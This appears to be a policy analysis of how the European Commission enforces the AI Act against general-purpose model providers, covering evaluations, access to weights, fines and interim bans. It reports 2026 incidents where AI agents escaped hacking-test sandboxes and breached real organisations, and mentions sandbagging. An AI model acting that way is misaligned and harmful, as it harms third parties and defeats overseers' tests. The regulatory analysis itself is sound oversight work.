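If a provider's answers are vague, the Commission can formally request information under Article 91 of the Act. It can ask for the documentation that the Act requires providers to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

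Companies that have not signed the Code can expect more of these requests. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories greater trust and warns other providers that they will have to supply more detail.

A case can also begin with a complaint from a company that builds on the model. The firm with the CV-screening tool, for example, might complain that the developer had not told it enough about the model's limitations. The Commission must hear the firm's views before closing any proceedings that resulted from its complaint. But the developer could retaliate by charging the firm more or ending its access to the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) recommended treating complainants' identities as confidential by default, but the final text contains no such rule.

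### Two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

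Under the second ground, the Office doesn't have to request documents first or suspect the provider of breaking a rule. In the invented case, it could test the model's hacking ability even if the Model Report looked flawless. If a model has no systemic risk, the Office has to ask for information first and explain why the answers were not enough.

Before demanding access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted this step to be compulsory because the provider's existing documents might make access unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional. A compulsory dialogue might have prevented some unnecessary evaluations, but it would have let a reluctant provider delay urgent ones.

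### How deep the access can go

The Commission's decision must specify the access required and the deadline for providing it. The implementing regulation lists an API, internal access, source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, but the list is open-ended. Access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with the model.

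The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle. Without them, a provider could formally comply while offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. The provider must also ensure that technical or other constraints do not materially impede the evaluation.

This goes well beyond the access that outside evaluators normally get before release. Uuk supported it, citing METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. METR had acknowledged that its setup would not reliably detect sandbagging and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results.

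BSA objected most strongly to sharing model weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model or retrain it for another purpose, and BSA cited a 2024 RAND report that listed 38 ways to attack them. BSA also argued that Europe would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or worse intentions. Instead, it suggested API access with audit trails, joint testing, or a secure environment that the developer controls.

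The risk of theft justifies limiting how evaluators handle weights, but not ruling out access altogether. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to take a copy, so its experts could work on the developer's premises. Access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A test of whether the October model can break into a network may need only an API and a version without safeguards. If the developer's low score made the Office suspect sandbagging, the case for examining the model's internals would be much stronger.

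Access to infrastructure is a practical problem with open models. As BSA pointed out, thousands of unrelated companies may run copies of such a model on computers that its provider doesn't control. The final text doesn't explain how the provider could give the Commission access to those computers.

The Commission can also require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the test questions private, much as the Code's rule on prompts does for external evaluators. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, replied that logs help protect models from theft, a protection the Act requires from providers of models with systemic risk. BSA added that without logs, a provider could not verify that evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose,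 and proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol.

Both sides have a point, because their concerns involve different logs. The Commission needs to keep its prompts and the model's answers secret, while the developer mainly needs to know who opened the weights and whether anyone copied them. The words "to the extent necessary" can be read as allowing logging of prompts and answers to be switched off while access to the weights is still logged.

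### Choosing the independent experts

The Commission can test the model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can choose the experts through an open call, directly from the scientific panel, or under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. CCIA Europe opposed appointing panel members directly, partly because the panel's job is to warn the Office about risks. A panel member who had voted for an alert about the October model might be reluctant to find the model harmless. The Commission could avoid this by choosing a member who had not worked on the alert.

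When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to providers, such as recent contracts, and any earlier appointments as a Commission evaluator. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The Commission must also assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

Uuk considered the draft's criteria weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the past five years. Uuk nevertheless wanted a transitional period until 2 August 2028, in which past ties would not disqualify anyone, so that specialists could leave AI companies and become evaluators. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the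 previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert.

The final regulation omits the transitional period, the automatic exclusion, and the 12-month ban that Uuk proposed on joining a provider after an evaluation. An expert could therefore evaluate the October model in spring and take a job with its developer in summer. The flexible test is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the Commission would have lost few candidates by banning them from moving straight to the company they had evaluated.

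The developer can submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or expertise. CCIA Europe had asked for a right to object because a developer may know about an expert's past lawsuits or ties to competitors. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the observations meet a high standard: they must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The developer has no veto. In such a small field, a veto would let companies reject their toughest critics until only lenient evaluators were left.

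### Measures and binding commitments

If the Commission's experts confirm that the October model is much better at hacking than the developer reported, the Commission can ask for changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- The provider can be asked to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives.
- If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the provider can be asked to reduce that risk.
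- The provider can be asked to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for neglecting that duty, but it is less clear whether it can order the developer to do the missing tests. The Commission could run its own evaluation and then demand better safeguards, or restrict the model until the developer had tested it properly. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* supports reading the power broadly, since it treats requests for measures as a way of enforcing providers' obligations in general, but recitals are not legally binding.

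The Office may offer another structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The October developer might offer to block certain hacking requests, restrict the most capable version to vetted customers, and have an outside evaluator test the next version before release. If the Commission accepted testing as a way of reducing risk, the developer's voluntary promise under the Code would become a legal obligation. If the developer later broke its commitments, the Commission could reopen the case.

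### From preliminary findings to a decision

The Commission can also open proceedings that may end in a fine. It can request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures before opening them, so it may already have much of the evidence when they begin.

The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, with a possible extension for good reasons. The reply may run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words in total, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. CCIA Europe called for exceptions to the page limit in complex cases, but the deadline is a more serious constraint because the developer may have to repeat weeks of experiments to challenge a technical finding.

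The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the whole unredacted file, but they may not share it with the developer's employees. This protects competitors' secrets, though it makes the defence harder if only the developer's engineers understand a particular test. The regulation provides only for written observations. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, both of which are standard in competition cases.

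The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the October developer sends a misleading answer on 15 December 2026, the period runs until December 2031. If the infringement continues, the five years begin only when it stops. Investigative steps, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restart the five-year period. The Commission's time to impose a fine still expires after ten years at the latest, not counting time spent in court.

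### How large a fine could be

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to comply with a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused a measure the Commission requested, or denied access for an evaluation.

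Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model whether it neglects its evaluations or withholds information or access, so a provider can't reduce the maximum by refusing to cooperate with the Commission. Christoph describes a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the Act applies those figures, in Article 99, to those who mislead notified bodies or national authorities.

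Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or roughly €324 billion at $1.08 to the euro. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the ceiling would be:

0.03 × €324 billion ≈ €9.7 billion

This agrees with Christoph's estimate of more than €9 billion. A real case would use turnover from the financial year before the decision, so the figure would be different. If a company's turnover is less than €500 million, 3% of it is less than the fixed maximum of €15 million, which applies instead. A young developer with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to 15% of that amount.

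Actual fines are likely to be much lower than the maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments made, including those under the Code. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms, according to a legal update by Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova. That is less than 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. At the same share, a developer with €10 billion in revenue would pay about €27 million.

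The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A single fine may not be enough to make a company stop refusing access. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but doesn't specify when the Commission may impose them or how high they can be. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap, but it did not. The 2026 amendments do provide for periodic penalties for AI systems that the Office supervises. If a developer refused access to both its model and a recruitment tool built on it, the Commission would therefore have a clear basis for daily penalties only over the tool.

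### Can the Commission block a release?

An investigation may not finish before a model's planned launch, so Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence is convincing at first sight, before the provider has had a full chance to answer it. The Commission must also order the measures before it opens proceedings.

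The wording fits a model awaiting release, but the Commission would have to find an infringement as well as a danger. A developer might test a model thoroughly, report its alarming hacking ability honestly, and decide that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. To block the release, the Commission would need evidence that the assessment or the safeguards did not meet the Act's requirements.

It is also uncertain which duties a developer can break before releasing a model. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One relatively clear breach would be failing to notify the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk. But if the developer had only sent the notification late, a court might consider a ban on the model disproportionate.

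The Commission would have a better case against a new version of a model already on the market, because it counts the two as one model and could argue that the duties already apply. In the hypothetical case, evidence that the developer had neglected its hacking tests in October could support an order against a more capable version planned for January.

Before issuing such an order, the Commission would want at least three kinds of evidence. It would need test results showing that the new version could do serious damage. Because evaluators often measure a model's abilities with the safeguards switched off, the Commission would also need evidence that attackers could get around the safeguards customers would encounter. Finally, it would need documents indicating a breach, such as records showing that the developer had tested the model only once and without tools. These documents may be the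 hardest to obtain in time, since the Model Report may not arrive until after release, so the Commission would probably have to request them weeks before the launch.

An order would also face a legal challenge. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create a power the Act doesn't contain. The objection is serious. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", a phrase that does not naturally describe a ban. Legislators wrote the Commission's interim powers over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself.

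The Commission can best reply that Article 93 already lets it request the restriction or withdrawal of a model without opening proceedings. On that view, Article 5(3) adds only a faster procedure. No court has decided this, so the Commission would be safer relying on Article 93 wherever it can. Its orders would also be easier to enforce, because Article 101 allows fines for refusing an Article 93 measure but does not mention interim measures.

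The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which weakens CCIA Europe's complaint that they would have no right to be heard. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

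Uuk supported interim measures but saw no reason to confine them to the period before proceedings open. The restriction gives the Commission a reason to delay opening proceedings if it thinks it may need an emergency order. If it opened a case in December and discovered a much more serious danger in February, it could no longer use Article 5(3) in that case and would have to rely on Article 93.

The Commission can block a release, but this power is suited to emergencies. To use it, the Commission has to discover the problem and gather the evidence before the launch.

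### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). The table compares that draft with the text adopted in July.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
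| Length of the answer | 50 pages | 50 pages |
| Extent of access | No express link to the purpose of the evaluation | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Logging | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
| Experts' earlier contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
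| Providers' concerns about an expert | No formal way to raise them | Reasoned observations, which can lead to dismissal |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase deleted, with more examples of valid reasons |
| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | Unchanged |

Industry gained an extra week to reply, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. Industry also secured a limit on access and a way to challenge experts. The Commission kept its access to model weights, employee-level access, the logging power and interim measures, despite industry's efforts to remove them, so it has almost everything it needs for a thorough evaluation.

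The Future of Life Institute had asked for declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence, and the final text includes both. However, the declarations do not have to cover all the ties that Uuk listed, and the Commission does not have to publish even a summary of an evaluation. If its experts found that a developer had badly understated a model's abilities and the company quietly fixed the problem, other developers and the public might never learn what had gone wrong.

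### The pace of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has used similar powers under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Those duties began in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case within months but imposed no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes. It issued its first fine in December 2025.

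| Company | Proceedings opened | Outcome by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Fine of €120 million in December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Fine of €550 million in July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta | April 2024 | Preliminary findings on scam advertisements in December 2026 | 31 months, with no decision yet |
| Temu | October 2024 | Fine of €200 million by July 2026 | Less than 21 months |

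Enforcement sped up in 2026. In November, European Commission (2026) posts listed preliminary findings against TikTok, and the Commission accepted commitments from Meta. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes changes to how users report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions. A fine can also lead to changes. In October, Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reported that the Commission had approved Temu's plan to comply.

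The Commission has been willing to penalise poor risk assessment as well as harmful content. According to Patašiūtė and colleagues, it found that AliExpress had underestimated the resources it needed for moderation and used inadequate metrics to measure how well that moderation worked. A similar argument would work against a model developer that gave its evaluators too little time or chose a test too easy to reveal a dangerous ability.

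A company's own reports can also become evidence against it. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission pointed out that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Model Reports could give the AI Office similar evidence if a developer kept identifying the same weakness and releasing new models without fixing it.

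The older law also covers some AI products directly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after sexualised images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. The case concerns how X handled the risk, not whether Grok's developer evaluated the underlying model properly.

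Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings against the two companies could open as early as December 2026. If those cases took 21 to 28 months, any fines would come between September 2028 and April 2029. The models in question would probably be long out of date by then, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra within months. A fine could still make developers more careful with later models, but the Commission would need a binding commitment, a restriction or an interim order much sooner to protect people from a model while they are using it.

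## July to December 2026: the first requests for information and the dispute over testing before release

The AI Office's first case against a developer of general-purpose models may concern safety tests that went wrong. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Under the AI Act, developers should test their most capable models for hacking abilities before release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act also requires them to run the tests safely.

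### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, both running with fewer safeguards than usual. A week later OpenAI added that the pre-release model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

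OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a full technical report, attributes most of the intrusion to the internal model. The agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, including copying private evaluation data into a public dataset. An OpenAI team had seen agents get unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious the problem was, and hacking tests resumed. A fine requires intent or negligence, so what OpenAI knew in May could matter a great deal in deciding whether to impose one.

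OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The other two incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

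Anthropic's tests used an environment from Irregular, an outside evaluator. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until July. Involving an outside evaluator did not prevent the accident, and sharing responsibility may have made it easier for each company to assume that the other had checked.

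Other developers have had similar accidents. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a hacking test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

### Who received requests, and when

The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. By 26 August, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

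Probably far fewer than 30 companies had to answer questions about safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview with Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and describes two separate sets of requests. The set that went to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The other went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered three subjects:

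- how they protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems
- what access they give external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

The questions about evaluators let the AI Office check what signatories write in their Model Reports about how outside evaluators influenced a release. A company's answer could show, for example, that it received ten recommendations and acted on one.

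It is less certain that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients in August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese-language article by Zhang Ying, lists both, but the Commission had not published the recipients' names. Virkkunen also said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

The evidence is firmer for October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the breaches. According to Constantin, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

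In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen mentioned requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same three subjects, so she was probably referring to those. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes narrower questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, about the details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Most likely, a general round of requests went out in late August and specific questions to the two companies followed by mid-October. Stanciuc dates those questions to October, though that may only be when journalists learned of them.

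In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", and it had not formally accused either company of breaking the Act.

### The case for an exemption

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. Article 2(6) excludes models that their developers built and use only for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also excludes models used in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

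Zhang argues that if an unreleased model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, it cannot be one with systemic risk, and its developer has no duty under the Act to evaluate it, secure it or report incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* similarly notes that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, but OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

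Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can act while a developer is still testing a model.

The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached the real world by accident, and neither company had planned such a trial, so this exception probably doesn't apply. The article also requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules.

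### The case that the duties cover development

The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, described this position a year before the incidents, so the Commission did not invent it for the two cases. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, also believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs.

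Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing a model as well as from releasing or using it. A hacking test without adequate containment is a risk that stems from development. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code of Practice, which commits them to managing systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle".

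Article 55 describes where a risk comes from but does not specify when the duty to address it begins. A provider could therefore accept that it must deal with risks from development and still argue that the duty applies only once the model is on the market. The Code's commitment is clearer about timing, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law.

The duty to notify gives the Commission a better argument. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a provider has to inform it once the provider knows that a model still in development will belong to the most advanced class. This duty would make little sense if the law did not recognise a model until its release. At least some of the Act's rules must therefore apply to unreleased models, despite the exception in the definition. But the argument is strongest for a model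 that the developer intends to sell.

Incident reports give some evidence of how the two sides have treated the question in practice. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, and note that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

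If the Commission considers that report compulsory, it must think the duty covers at least some accidents during testing. OpenAI's reports are weaker evidence that the company agrees, because a provider may report an incident as a precaution, and the Commission has made clear that doing so is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Yet in November 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that stakeholders needed guidance on the research exemptions in Article 2(6) and (8), and promised to work on it "with priority". A court could take that acknowledgement as a sign that the law was unclear when the companies ran their tests.

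### Models already on the market

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers only what happens before release. OpenAI described only its other model as pre-release, so GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have been on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face breach. If it was on sale in the EU, OpenAI already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and the Commission can argue that these include risks from OpenAI's own tests. This is probably the Commission's strongest case against OpenAI, even though GPT-5.6 Sol did less of the damage than the other model.

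The same argument would apply to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 if Anthropic had released them before the tests. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show which came first, but the AI Office can demand the dates.

OpenAI's internal model might also count as a model on the market, because the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. OpenAI says the internal model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was produced by reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that normally starts from an already trained model. If both models came from the same pre-training run, the Commission could consider the internal one an unreleased version of a commercial product. OpenAI does not identify the run in its summary, so the AI Office would have to ask for that information too.

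### Models released after the test

If Anthropic later released the internal research model that broke into one of the three organisations, it would from then on have to assess the model's systemic risks, because Recital 97 states that the research exception is "without prejudice to the obligation to comply" once a model goes on the market. Anthropic could hardly leave an attack on a real company out of that assessment.

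It is harder to argue that releasing the model would turn the earlier test into a breach, because a developer needs to know which rules apply when it runs a test and may not yet have decided whether to sell the model. The Commission avoids this problem by arguing that the duties applied all along. If a court rejected that view, the developer would have to learn from the accident before release, but the Commission could not penalise it under the Act for letting the accident happen.

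### Models used only inside the company

The hardest case for the Commission is a model that comes from a separate pre-training run and is never sold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still apply to such a model and that companies cannot assume otherwise. Andrš considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use AI internally to build more AI.

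*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, as covering models that only their developer uses. Pistillo, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, also checks these readings against the research exemptions and finds that the provisions can complement each other. A court could, for example, exempt experiments on a model but not the company's everyday use of it.

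OpenAI was testing its internal model, not using it to serve customers, which favours an exemption under Article 2(8). The exemption under Article 2(6) would be harder to claim because it requires scientific research to be the model's sole purpose. OpenAI says it runs hacking evaluations partly to decide what safeguards its products need, which is a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one.

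The Commission considers that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. That may explain why it asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based there. Recital 97 also supports the Commission's view, since it states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". But a recital cannot override the definition in Article 3, and a break-in that nobody intended is hard to describe as placing a product on the market.

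Even if the Commission wins on scope, it may struggle to impose a fine for the breaches themselves. The breaches took place between April and July 2026, when the duties already applied but Article 101, the legal basis for fines, did not. The companies could argue that the Commission is punishing them retroactively. Its case would be stronger if it found that poor risk management had continued after 2 August, or that a company had given misleading answers to its questions.

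### What the outcome would mean for evaluation before release

| Model | If testing before release is exempt | If the duties cover development |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the market | The duties apply to further tests of the model | The same |
| Released later | The AI Office may first learn of a failed test from the Model Report, at or after launch | The Office can demand information and changes before launch |
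| Used only internally | The developer need not evaluate it under the Act | The developer must evaluate it, though perhaps without an outsider |

The last row shows a gap that would remain even if the Commission won. The Code requires external evaluation before a model goes on the market, so a signatory could argue that the requirement doesn't apply to a model it never sells. Article 55 would require the company to evaluate the model, but its own staff could do all the work. OpenAI's internal model could have gone through that process without any outside evaluator seeing it before the breach.

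An exemption would also cast doubt on whether the Commission could examine a new model before launch. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes evaluation before release as one of the Commission's new powers. But if the Act does not apply until release, a developer could refuse access until then, unless the model was a version of one already on sale.

If the duties cover development, developers and outside evaluators will have to spend more on containing the models they test. That could reduce the already small number of qualified evaluators. Developers might also leave a model's safeguards on during tests, which would be safer but reveal less about what the model can do. The AI Office could limit this effect by setting requirements for the test environment but not for the test itself.

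Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should specify what they could require after an incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. He considers measures against a single model weak because the provider can say that it has shut the model down and is using another. OpenAI had deactivated its internal model before the Commission's powers began. A binding commitment on how OpenAI contains all its models during tests would therefore achieve more than an order against the deactivated model.

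Such commitments could also end the proceedings without a decision on the research exemption. This would bring quicker improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but other developers would still not know whether the Act covers their tests. Legislators could settle the matter by amending the Act. Zhang points to Illinois, where a 2026 law on advanced AI explicitly covers development, although its main disclosure duties begin only when a company deploys a model.
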